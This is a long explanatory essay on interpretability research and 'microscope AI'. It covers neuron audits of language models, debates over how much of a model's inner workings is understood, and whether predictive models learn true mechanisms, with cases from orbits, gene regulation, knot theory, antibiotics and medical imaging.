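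Cammarata's claims about language models rest on a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. A neuron in this kind of model can be active in a positive or a negative direction, and the audit counts these two "poles" separately. About 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood. Cammarata argues that much of what had looked like confusion comes from how neurons grow during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final examples might call the neuron polysemantic, although each step naturally extended the one before.

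In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. But the two figures come from different models and different tests. The 2023 project scored each description by how well another model could use it to simulate the neuron's activity, whereas the new audit counts how many main jobs a pole has. The rise surely comes partly from better tools and newer models, and partly from the change of test.

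Cammarata acknowledges how much the result depends on such choices. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to steam engines and stories about other voyages, so the number of functions an auditor assigns it depends on the weakest response they count. The same neuron seemed to have unrelated functions until somebody noticed that it often becomes active when the next word is "boat", a pattern the tool had missed because it analyzed only the preceding words. He gives a rough overall number mainly because early reviewers felt lost without one, and he advises against relying on it too heavily.

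### Testing the descriptions

A description of a neuron is more useful if it predicts something. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, where Cammarata works, tested descriptions this way on a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They first switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. The remaining strong activations, which are the easiest to describe, therefore account for most of the model's performance.

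Bushnaq's warning also applies here. An early rule of thumb is that ten times as much training compute lowers the loss by about 11%, so a model with 2.9% more loss is about as good as one trained with a little over half the compute. That drop in performance matters, though it is much smaller than the one Bushnaq estimated for autoencoders. The experiment also removes weak activations without explaining the strong ones.

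For strong activations, AI agents ran experiments and wrote descriptions in plain language. A second model used each description to judge whether the neuron would become active in a given passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. But if a neuron is strongly active in one passage out of a thousand, a judge that errs on 5% of passages of either kind will wrongly flag about fifty passages for every one it flags correctly. A harder test was to switch a neuron off and replace it with a simulation based on its description. For strong activations, the simulations undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

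These tests examine one neuron at a time. Replacing every neuron in a layer with a simulation would be closer to what a microscope requires, and small errors in each simulation could then build up, as Bushnaq described for autoencoders.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached similar conclusions by looking at what neurons contribute to a model's output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responded to inputs that look unrelated, but it added the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of when the neuron becomes active never mentioned John, so an inspector who relied on it would have missed what the neuron does.

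To make the model recall a fact incorrectly, the researchers usually had to change many neurons, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. Facts are therefore spread across many neurons yet still readable, which is encouraging for microscope AI. However, reading even one fact requires working out how those neurons combine.

The results of such tests depend heavily on the text researchers use. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that an explanation should predict what a model does in unfamiliar situations and be more informative than reading the prompt. The post suggests testing explanations on gibberish, attempts to trick the model, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. A description that holds only for ordinary text may capture what usually accompanies a neuron's activity but miss what the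 neuron computes.

### How 90% and 0.01% can both be right

Several researchers thought the essay had oversold its findings. According to *Media Monitor*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture significantly. Cammarata accepted that some readers had taken his claims too far and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

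Hilton's figure and Cammarata's measure different things. An inspector could correctly label every neuron in the modular addition network with the wave it follows and still not know that the network multiplies waves together, or that this adds the two numbers. An audit of single neurons doesn't measure how well someone understands the way the parts combine.

Qwen3-32B gives a sense of the scale. According to its published specifications, it has 64 layers with 25,600 MLP neurons in each:

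64 × 25,600 = 1,638,400 neurons, or about 3.3 million poles.

If 2 to 4% of the poles are not understood, between 66,000 and 131,000 remain, the equivalent of 33,000 to 66,000 whole neurons. That is a large but manageable backlog. The connections are another matter. Each neuron adds its output to a running total that every later layer reads, so it can directly affect any neuron in any later layer. The number of such pairs is

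25,600² × (64 × 63) / 2 ≈ 1.3 trillion.

Tracing 130 million of these connections would cover 0.01% of them. There is no agreed way to measure how much of a model's "inner workings" someone understands, and Hilton may have had a different measure in mind. Counting connections, though, a person who understood 90% of the neurons could still understand less than 0.01% of how they interact.

Counting every pair overstates the task, because most connections probably have little effect. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons to account for subject-verb agreement in Llama. If just 25 connections per neuron mattered in Qwen3-32B, a full account would have about 41 million entries, close to the number of lines in the Linux kernel. One person checking one entry a minute would need about 340 working years. This estimate excludes the model's 4,096 attention heads, which move information from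 one word to another, and any effect that depends on several neurons at once. AI systems might do much of the checking, but someone would first have to know which connections to check, and those differ from prompt to prompt.

The unexplained neurons may also be especially important for microscope AI, even though there are few of them. Auditors label neurons with concepts they already have, such as the Titanic or kinds of car. A neuron that tracks something no person has noticed is more likely than most to end up among the 2 to 4% left unexplained. It might also get a familiar label that nearly fits, as the supposed cat-and-car neuron did, and be counted as understood.

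## Does a model that predicts well contain the right explanation?

Researchers can describe accurately what a model has learned and still be wrong about the world. Microscope AI therefore works only if researchers read the model correctly and the model has learned how its subject works. Often the only evidence that it has learned this is that it predicts well. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because quite different explanations can fit the same data.

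Take an invented example with two genes, A and B. A third gene switches both on together, so their activity is always equal. In three cells, the activity of both genes is 1, 2 and 3, and the cells grow at rates of 2, 4 and 6. One model computes growth as 2A and another computes it as 2B. Neither makes any errors. In fact, every model of the form

growth = w_A · A + w_B · B, with w_A + w_B = 2,

fits the data perfectly. An inspector who opened the first model would report that A drives growth, and an inspector who opened the second would report that B does. Interventions on the models would confirm both reports, yet they can't both be true of the cells. Now suppose a biologist switches off A in the third cell and leaves B at 3. The first model predicts no growth, and the second still predicts 6.

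Statisticians call this abundance of equally accurate models the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Whether it makes microscope AI unworkable depends on which of the possible explanations models tend to learn.

### Planetary orbits

Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also accounts for much else. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network trained to make predictions like Kepler's would learn an explanation like Newton's. They simulated 10 million solar systems using Newton's laws, so they knew the right answer, and trained a transformer to predict each planet's next position from the earlier ones. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions accounted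 for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

They then applied what they call an inductive bias probe. Unlike the probes described earlier, it doesn't read activations. A few examples can be generalised in many ways, and the way a model generalises reveals which similarities it treats as important. The test has four steps:

1. Choose a candidate account of the world. Here it was the Newtonian state of a system, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
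2. Invent many small tasks whose answers depend only on that state. Vafa and colleagues made 100 tasks with 100 examples each.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each task, which means training it a little further.
4. Compare the copies' answers on new orbits. If the model organises orbits by their Newtonian state, orbits in similar states should get similar answers.

The planet model did badly, often giving similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

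In a more direct test, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the model to predict the force on each planet. Its predictions were poor, and they used a program that searches for short formulas to find the law those predictions implied. The correct law, Newton's, is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When applied to a comparison model that had the true state, the program found Newton's law every time.

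The strange formulas shouldn't be taken literally, since such a program returns a formula even when there is no simple law to find. The test is also harder than it looks, because a planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit around a much heavier sun and so is difficult to infer from positions alone. But this doesn't explain the missing 1/r², and a second model, trained on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, failed in much the same way.

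Research on Othello, a board game in which players place and flip discs, suggests why this happens. Vafa and colleagues trained several kinds of network to predict moves, and the networks' top predictions were legal about 90% of the time. They then scored how reliably each network gave the same answer for sequences of moves that lead to the same board, and how reliably it gave different answers for different boards. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62, while a transformer not trained on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84. In the other kinds of network, training raised the first score but lowered the second. When a network fine-tuned to reconstruct the board got it wrong, the wrong board often allowed the same legal moves as the right one. Training a model to predict pushes it to learn the distinctions that affect its predictions, and much less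 to learn any others.

These tests measure how a model behaves after more training, whereas microscope AI means examining the model as it is. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked inside the model in *From Kepler to Newton*. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the model began training with unrelated representations for neighbouring bins. It never fully learned which bins were close together, so it could hardly have computed a force that depends on distance.

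Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on simpler orbits. They supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that the models would learn to cope with small errors. They also varied how many past positions a model could see. Two are enough in principle, because over a short time step Δt Newton's law gives approximately

r_next ≈ 2 r_now − r_previous − Δt² · GM · r_now / |r_now|³,

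where r is the planet's position relative to the sun, M is the sun's mass and G is the gravitational constant. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last is the pull of the sun. A model that sees only two positions has to work out that pull, while one that sees a hundred can fit an ellipse and follow it round.

Linear probes found this difference. In the model given two positions, they recovered the force almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999, where 1 is perfect) and the dimensions of the ellipse less well (about 0.9). In the model given a hundred positions, they recovered the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. The hundred-position model also made better long-range predictions, because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise. Someone choosing between the models by accuracy would therefore have chosen the Keplerian one.

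Discovering the ellipses would still have been a good result for microscope AI in 1600, when nobody knew that planets move in very nearly elliptical orbits. But someone who knew only the ellipses couldn't have worked out how to send a rocket to the moon. The usual limits of linear probes apply here too.

### Genes that vary together

Microscope AI would be useful in biology because researchers there usually don't know the right answer in advance. Geneformer and scGPT are foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data for many tasks. Each learned to predict some of the genes in a cell from others, using measurements of gene activity in roughly 30 million single cells. Biologists would like to learn from these models which genes regulate others, or switch them on or off. Some have treated strong attention between two genes inside the model as a sign that one regulates the other.

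*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability* (Kendiukhov, 2026) tested whether Geneformer's attention predicts which genes are affected when experiments reduce the activity of one gene at a time. The score is the chance that an affected gene ranks above an unaffected one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Attention scored 0.704, and plain correlation, which measures only whether two genes vary together, scored 0.703. Ranking each gene by its variance, meaning how much its activity differs from cell to cell, scored 0.881, even though variance contains no information about which gene the experimenters had changed. Some genes respond to almost anything, and this accounted for most of what could be predicted. Adding attention to a few such simple statistics did not improve the predictions.

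Kendiukhov also switched off the 50 attention heads that best matched known regulation, and the score barely changed. Switching off 20 random heads lowered it slightly more. In retinal cells, attention did beat correlation, but it still added almost nothing to the simple statistics. Nobody has a model known to contain the true regulation to try the method on, so the test itself could account for some of the failure.

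Attention is only one part of a network, so in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) also looked at the activations. The autoencoders extracted 82,525 features from Geneformer, and about half matched something in databases of known biology, such as cell division or DNA repair, so the model clearly contains a lot of biology. But when Kendiukhov ran cells with a suppressed transcription factor (a protein that regulates other genes) through the model, the features that changed matched the factor's known targets in only 3 of 48 cases. Training the autoencoders on more varied cells raised this to 5. Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer is at fault, not the autoencoders. That is plausible but not proven, since the second experiment ruled out only one possible fault in the autoencoders, and the list of known targets is far from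 complete.

These models also may not predict experiments well. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven deep learning models, five of them foundation models, on experiments that boosted two genes at once. Adding up the effects of boosting each gene alone gave better predictions than any of the seven. Foundation models do better on some measures in newer benchmarks, and the review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* describes the question as unsettled. If the models do predict experiments poorly, they are a milder warning than the planet model, because an ordinary test of their predictions would reveal the problem.

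### Training for mechanisms

Even when a model has learned something true, training may have split it across unrelated parts of the network. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared small networks that draw the same picture. Some came from a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by picking the ones they liked. The others were trained by gradient descent to copy those pictures. The outputs were nearly identical, but the internal representations differed. In a bred network that drew a skull, changing a single weight could open or close the mouth, while similar changes to the trained copy distorted the picture in ways that had no such meaning. Kumar and colleagues call the trained copy's representation fractured, because it splits one idea across unrelated parts, and entangled, because it mixes things that ought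 to be separate.

They suggest that large models may be fractured too, though networks that each draw a single picture are weak evidence for this. If they are right, a model could represent gravity as many separate rules, each accurate for some orbits, and someone inspecting it would find no single law. The five formulas from the planet model are consistent with that account, but also with a model that had learned nothing about forces.

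In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) argue that interpretability explains the model, not the world. Ordinary training rewards prediction, so a model can organise what it learns in any way that predicts well. If it never learned the right mechanism, better tools for reading it won't help. They propose building the search for explanations into training, in what they call mechanistic world models.

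Such a model would have a library of reusable mechanisms. Each mechanism consists of a rule and the kinds of variable it applies to. Gravity, for example, would take two masses and their positions and return a force, and the same entry would serve for the Earth and the sun, or the moon and the Earth. Training would try to minimise the sum of three things:

prediction error + complexity of the variables and mechanisms + a penalty for failing to reuse mechanisms across systems.

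A separate law of gravity for each sample of solar systems would score poorly on the last two terms. Nobody has built a full system of this kind. Posner and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary predictive models might develop some of these properties through scale alone.

The work of Liu and colleagues supports this argument in part, because it confirms that the training set-up decides which explanation a model learns. It also weakens the argument, because a fairly ordinary transformer reached something like Newton's account after a few changes, without any library of mechanisms. But the decisive change was to limit the model to two past positions, and a researcher who didn't already know Newton's laws might not have picked two. A preference for simplicity also has limits. In the invented example, it would favour 2A or 2B over a mixture, but it couldn't choose between them.

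Posner and colleagues also want their models to suggest which experiments would be most informative. This goes beyond microscope AI in a way that matters for safety. People could still decide whether to run the experiments, but they would be relying on the model's advice, which Hubinger's proposal was meant to avoid.

### Where models do hold recognisable structure

Some results are more encouraging. The modular addition network contained a correct general method. Posner and colleagues acknowledge that protein models trained only on sequences have features for binding sites and recurring structural motifs. Researchers have also found information in these models about which parts of a folded protein touch. *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT* (2026) reports that one of the models that did poorly on regulation contains an organised map of how blood cells develop, and turns that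 map into a working algorithm. The next section describes research that has gone beyond known biology.

The successes and failures differ in what the task demands. The addition network had to add pairs it had never seen, and no collection of shortcuts did that as well as the general method. When two parts of a protein are in contact, a mutation in one often has to be matched by a mutation in the other for the protein to keep working, so representing contacts directly helps a model predict sequences. Filling in a missing gene, however, requires knowing only which genes vary together, not whether one controls the other.

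Most of the structure that researchers have recovered from biological models describes how things group, such as types of cell or sets of genes that work together. Regulation is a different kind of claim, about what would happen if somebody intervened, and measurements of undisturbed cells often can't settle it. The data therefore matter as much as the network. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found that a simple linear model did best when its description of the genes came from earlier experiments on genes. Descriptions that foundation models had learned from ordinary cells helped much less.

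### Checking a claim against the world

One easy check is to train several models independently and see whether they give the same explanation. Baxter and Germani (2026), in *Foundational values for foundation models*, argue that when separate models explain a disease in the same way, the explanation is more likely to reflect the disease itself. (A later section covers the broader tendency of models to develop similar representations.) Agreement helps rule out accidents of a single training run, but it does little to rule out errors caused by flawed data. In the invented example, gradient descent treats the two genes identically, so a linear model that starts with both weights at zero always arrives at growth = A + B. A thousand such models would all give the genes equal weight, even if B did nothing. Agreement is stronger evidence when the models learned from different kinds of data.

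New data help most where the competing explanations disagree. More orbits of the usual kind wouldn't distinguish Kepler's account from Newton's. But if something hits a planet halfway through the record, a rule that fits one ellipse to the whole history will predict the wrong positions, while a rule that works out the force from the last two positions will soon be accurate again.

Researchers can also test their method for reading a model on data where they know the truth. Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models*, simulated cells with 128 genes and a fully known regulatory network. They trained a version of scGPT on these cells and compared what it relied on with the true network. How well the two appeared to match depended strongly on the choice of comparison, including which untrained or random baseline they used.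 The model's accuracy also depended on how it was measured. It was very good at producing predictions that could be matched to the right altered gene, but its average error across all genes was higher than if it had always predicted the average altered cell.

Experiment is the strongest check, and switching off gene A would settle the invented example. Explanations taken from a model can be unreliable and still help experimenters choose what to test. In Kendiukhov's data, only 2.8% of the pairs of genes showed an effect, so a microscope whose claims held up just 28% of the time would still give experimenters ten times as many hits as picking pairs at random. But many of the decisions that microscope AI is supposed to guide allow no such experiment. A government can't rerun a financial crisis with one suspected cause removed, so it would have to rely on agreement between models and on whatever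 new data arrived.

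## What have scientists discovered by inspecting trained models?

A reasonable standard for a discovery by inspection is that the finding must come from the model's internals and not be something its outputs alone would have revealed. It must also be new to people who know the subject, and be confirmed by something other than the model, such as a proof, an experiment or data that wasn't used in the finding. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, has given biologists many new structures that experiments later confirmed, but these don't count because biologists read them off its outputs.

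Methods differ in how much they examine a model's internals. Tracing features through a network clearly involves examining them. Saliency is a borderline case, because it uses gradients calculated through the whole network but reports only which inputs mattered. Altering the input and comparing the answers requires no access to the internals.

### Knots

A mathematical knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space, like a tangled string with its ends joined. Mathematicians tell knots apart with invariants, quantities that stay the same however someone moves the string without cutting it. The signature, an invariant from algebra, is a whole number that carries information about surfaces in four dimensions that have the knot as their edge. Other invariants come from geometry. The space around most knots has a natural curved geometry, called hyperbolic, which gives it a definite volume and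 many other measurements. Mathematicians knew of almost no connections between the algebraic and geometric invariants.

In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), a group of DeepMind researchers and mathematicians, looked for a connection between a knot's geometry and its signature. They assembled data on about 2.7 million knots and trained a network with three hidden layers of 300 neurons to predict the signature from about a dozen geometric measurements. The network was right for 78% of the knots it had not seen, compared with 25% for a simple baseline. Its wrong predictions were all off by 2, the smallest possible error because signatures are always even.

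That accuracy showed that a relationship existed. To find out what it involved, the group calculated a saliency score for each measurement xᵢ, averaged over all the knots in a data set X:

rᵢ = (1/|X|) Σ |∂L/∂xᵢ|,

where L is the network's loss. Three numbers stood out, and all of them describe the knot's cusp. Imagine a tube around the knot that widens until it touches itself. In hyperbolic geometry the surface of this tube is flat, and somebody who cut it open could lay it out as a parallelogram. One side, of length λ, runs along the knot. The other side, μ, runs around the tube and may lean to the left or right, so it takes two numbers to describe, the real and imaginary parts of a complex number. A second network that received only these three numbers did as well as the first. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) calls this decisive evidence that the information about the signature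 lies in the cusp. It didn't show how the three numbers combine.

The mathematicians worked that out themselves. They plotted the signature against the real part of μ, saw a curved pattern that depended on λ, and defined a new quantity, the natural slope:

slope(K) = Re(λ/μ) = λ Re(μ) / |μ|².

The slope, which is the real part of λ/μ, measures how far the parallelogram with sides λ and μ is from being a rectangle. The signature is roughly half the slope, and a straight line fitted to the slope alone predicted the signature as accurately as the original network had. For one knot with 12 crossings, λ is 27.72 and μ is −1.284 + 0.515i, so the slope is −18.6. Half of that is −9.3, and the signature is −8.

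The group first conjectured that the mismatch could grow only in line with the volume:

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| < c₁ vol(K) + c₂,

where σ is the signature and the constants are the same for every knot. Several large data sets agreed with this, but it was false. The group found counterexamples among about 36,000 knots that it had built for the purpose. Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021), in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*, explain what goes wrong. Take three strands of a knot that run in the same direction and give them q full twists. The slope changes by about −9q and twice the signature by about −8q, so the gap between them grows with q. The volume, however, stays below a fixed limit no matter how many twists there are, and no choice of constants can keep up.

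The theorem they proved allows for this:

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) / inj(K)³.

The injectivity radius, inj(K), becomes small when the space around the knot contains a very short closed path, which heavy twisting produces. It had been among the next most salient measurements after the three from the cusp, so the network also helped somewhat with the repair. The proof, which did not use the network, constructs a surface with the knot as its edge and applies an older theorem for calculating the signature from such a surface.

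*Illuminating new and known relations between knot invariants*, a 2022 paper by other researchers, calls this perhaps the most impressive result so far from using machine learning to understand knots.

The 2022 paper compares the result to the four colour theorem, whose proof showed that computers could help to prove theorems. In *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2021) pointed out that the network only picked three useful numbers out of twelve, and argued that conventional statistics would probably have done this without a network of 200,000 parameters. He may well be right, but this is an objection to the choice of tool. Many people had studied the field closely, and nobody had found the relationship by simpler means.

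The knot theorem is new and has been proved, which is the best confirmation possible. It came from the model's internals only if saliency analysis counts as inspecting them. Researchers could probably have identified the same three numbers without looking inside the network, by retraining it on different subsets of the measurements.

### Permutations

The other result in the *Nature* paper owes more to the network, as Ernest Davis accepts. It concerns permutations, or reorderings of a list. For certain pairs of permutations, mathematicians can draw a graph called a Bruhat interval. It contains all the permutations that lie between the two, with an arrow wherever swapping two items leads from one to another. Each pair also has a short formula called a Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomial, which matters in the theory of symmetry. A conjecture then about 40 years old held that the shape of the graph determines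 the polynomial, even without labels. The graphs can have 362,880 nodes, so people can't develop much intuition about them by looking.

Davies and colleagues trained a network on graphs from a set of 24,322, basing its design on known methods for the labelled version of the problem. The network predicted the polynomial's coefficients with accuracies between 63% and 98%. After the group tried other ways of presenting the graph, the accuracies rose to between about 96% and 99%.

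They then took the most salient 1% of nodes and counted the kinds of swap that connected them. Swaps involving the first or last position in the list were more common than expected by chance, and swaps of neighbouring items were rarer. The pattern held when they retrained the network ten times. The network had never received the labels that distinguish these swaps, and the mathematicians had not expected the pattern.

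It led them to split each graph into two parts, a many-dimensional cube and a graph from a shorter list. They proved that every graph has at least one such split from which an explicit formula gives the polynomial. Ernest Davis notes that the theorem doesn't provide a way to find that split. The group conjectured that the formula works for any split of this type, which would settle the old conjecture. They checked about three million graphs and found no counterexample, but had no proof when they published.

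The criticism of the knot result doesn't apply here, because no standard statistical method would search graphs this large for a pattern nobody had specified. But the clue still came from saliency, and it didn't show what the network did with those nodes.

### Antibiotics and judges

Some well-known findings came from explaining a model's predictions without examining its internals. Felix Wong and colleagues at MIT reported one in *Nature* in 2023. They tested 39,312 compounds to see which stopped the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* from growing and which harmed human cells. They trained neural networks on the results, then used the networks to score about 12 million more compounds. For each promising compound, a search algorithm removed parts of the molecule to find a smaller piece that the networks still scored as active. Compounds that shared such a piece formed a candidate class of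 antibiotics.

The team tested 283 compounds in the laboratory. One new class worked against MRSA, a bacterial strain that resists many antibiotics, and reduced infections in mice. MIT News reports the team's evidence that these compounds work by breaking down the difference in charge and acidity across the membranes of bacteria such as MRSA. Bacteria use this difference to make ATP, the molecule that stores energy for the cell. The compounds do not substantially damage human cell membranes.

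This finding is as well confirmed as any in biology or medicine discussed here, and it gave chemists a reason to look at a whole class of compounds instead of a list of individual ones. But the candidates came from the networks' scores, and the search only ran the networks on pieces of molecules and read the scores for those, so a chemist with access only to the outputs could have done the same.

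Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan, two economists, used a similar approach to study judges in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*. They trained a model on arrests in a North Carolina county to predict whether a judge would jail a defendant before trial. The defendant's mugshot accounted for up to half of the variation that the model could predict. To find out what about the face mattered, they generated realistic faces with a second network and altered them to raise the predicted chance of jail. Volunteers then described how the altered faces differed from the originals.

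The volunteers came up with two traits, how well-groomed the person looked and how full the face was. Defendants who looked well-groomed or full-faced were less likely to go to jail. Neither race and other demographic facts nor the traits psychologists had already studied explained this, and people with experience of the courts had not anticipated it. However, the volunteers saw only faces, not the model's internals. The records can also show only that appearance and detention are correlated, and defendants who look well-groomed may differ in other ways that a judge notices in court.

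### Features in protein and genome models

Researchers have applied sparse autoencoders to ESM-2, a model that learned to fill in missing parts of protein sequences, and Evo 2, which learned to predict DNA from organisms of every kind. The features for binding sites and structural motifs that Posner and colleagues mention came from ESM-2. In one study of that model, Elana Simon and James Zou matched features to as many as 143 known concepts in a single layer. In Evo 2, researchers found features for the boundaries between the coding and non-coding parts of genes, and for stretches of DNA that viruses had left in bacterial genomes.

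These findings are rediscoveries, but neither model received labels for them, so they show that the method can recover real biology from a model trained only to predict. Simon and Zou also used features to find proteins whose database entries lacked something the model had picked up. This helps fill gaps in the database, though the missing information was of a kind already known. Goodfire, which is studying genomic models with the Mayo Clinic, hopes that such models also contain patterns humans don't yet understand, such as unknown signs of disease.

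In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (2025), Rajiv Movva and colleagues used a related method to find hypotheses in text. They trained an autoencoder on a language model's representations of texts such as headlines, selected the features that best predicted an outcome such as clicks, and had another language model describe each feature. One feature, for example, picked out texts that mention surprise or shock. On real data, the method produced about twice as many statistically significant hypotheses as competing methods. The researchers considered some of these hypotheses new, both about headlines and about how the two American parties speak in Congress.

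In this method, the language model supplies the concepts, and ordinary statistics on the data link each concept to the outcome, so the model doesn't need to have learned anything about clicks. This is a less complete use of microscope AI than reading the relationship out of the model, but it may be more reliable because the relationship comes from the data.

### DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease

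The clearest attempt to get a new biological finding from a model's internals is Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, published in January 2026. It describes work with Prima Mente, the company that built a 7-billion-parameter model called Pleiades. The model was trained on human DNA and its methylation, chemical marks on the DNA that affect which genes are active. Some of the data came from short DNA fragments that dying cells release into the blood.

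Prima Mente had trained a classifier on top of Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's disease from these fragments. It used blood samples from 81 people, about half of whom had the disease. Goodfire wanted to know what the classifier relied on and expected it to be methylation, which earlier research had linked to Alzheimer's.

Probes showed that Pleiades represented both the methylation and the length of each fragment. To find out which of the two the classifier used, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's last layer and used gradients to trace the classifier's decisions back to individual features. Nine features accounted for most of its performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length. The model's representations of different lengths also lay along a U-shaped curve, which bent distinctively near lengths that biologists already knew to be significant.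 One of these is 167 base pairs, the length of DNA that wraps around a single spool of protein plus the short piece linking that spool to the next.

The researchers next tried to classify people without the original model. They calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates, and kept the 11 that were most consistently useful in the 81 people. They then built a simple statistical model from these 11 numbers and tested whether it could classify 25 people from a different study. The scoring is the same as in the Geneformer tests, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

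| Measurements used | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell type of origin | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

Fragment length did better than chance, but with 25 people, the uncertainty intervals are too wide to show that it beats methylation. The simple model did no better than chance on Parkinson's disease, which is some evidence that it doesn't just detect brain disease in general.

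Goodfire's *Life Sciences* page calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences from reverse-engineering a foundation model. The finding did come from the model's internals, and more clearly than the mathematical results did. It is also new for Alzheimer's, although cancer researchers already used fragment lengths. However, it has not been confirmed. Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length might reflect how the samples were collected instead of the disease, and said that tests in larger groups were under way.

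### Glyph

Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Glyph*, worked on a much larger scale, with records of 41,628 patients who had had an abdominal CT scan. They used three existing models, one each for the scans, the radiologists' written reports and the laboratory results. They trained sparse autoencoders on data from Stanford's main hospital to split the models' representations into 4,285 features. They then tested whether each feature predicted any of 141 diseases that a patient might develop one to four years after the scan.

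That makes 604,185 combinations, so thousands would look significant by chance at the usual threshold of 5%. Holland and colleagues divided the threshold by the number of combinations, and 4,463 associations were still significant. They involved 397 features, which the researchers call concepts.

The associations held up fairly well in other patients. 69% of them reappeared among other patients at the same hospital, and 74% at a community hospital outside Stanford. At the Mayo Clinic, in other states, 55% of those the researchers could test reappeared, but they could not test laboratory results there. These percentages use a more lenient threshold than the original, as is normal for a replication. One weakness is that the analysis treated each scan as independent, although some patients had several.

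An association can be real and still misleading. Fluid in the abdomen predicts liver cancer, for example, largely because cirrhosis causes both. To allow for this, the researchers fitted a model of the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = θT + r(W),

where p is the probability of the disease, T is the strength of the concept, and W contains the patient's age, sex, race, weight for height, drinking and smoking, along with up to ten other concepts. The function r can take almost any shape, and θ is the effect of the concept that remains. Only 27% of the associations survived at the original hospital. The concept for abdominal fluid lost 54 of its 68 associations, while a concept for cirrhosis kept its link with liver cancer.

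Most of the concepts that remained were familiar to doctors. For example, signs of cirrhosis predicted liver cancer, and signs of poor kidney function predicted kidney transplants. Concepts for abnormal cholesterol did not emerge as major predictors of heart disease, although cholesterol is one of its best-established causes. Holland and colleagues suggest this is because many of these patients were taking statins, which lower cholesterol. Someone who learned about heart disease only from these concepts could easily miss that lowering cholesterol is one of the main ways to prevent it.

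The researchers also checked whether descriptions of the concepts were accurate. A language model wrote a description from examples, then used it to sort 40 new patients, half of whom had the concept. If it got at least 75% right, the concept counted as interpretable. By this test, 88.6% of the concepts from radiology reports were interpretable, but only 52.5% of those from scans. The higher figure is unsurprising, because a radiologist had already put those findings into words. New signs of disease are more likely to be among the scan concepts that the reports could not explain.

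One of these concepts, labelled I76, was associated with later sepsis. When radiologists looked at the scans that activated it most, they saw bowels severely swollen with fluid. The reports had not consistently mentioned the swelling, but doctors already knew that a blocked bowel can let bacteria escape into the body.

The other, I87, was associated with 96 of the 141 diseases, more than any other concept. Of these associations, 93 reappeared at the community hospital and 73 at the Mayo Clinic, and 52 remained after adjusting for other factors. Covering parts of the scans showed that the concept depends on an area around the liver, the spleen and nearby veins. It often occurs in people who have had their gall bladder removed, but this doesn't explain its associations. Nobody yet knows what I87 is. It may be a sign of disease that doctors have never noticed, or a mixture of several familiar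 signs. At present, doctors could use it like any other risk score, but they would learn little from it.

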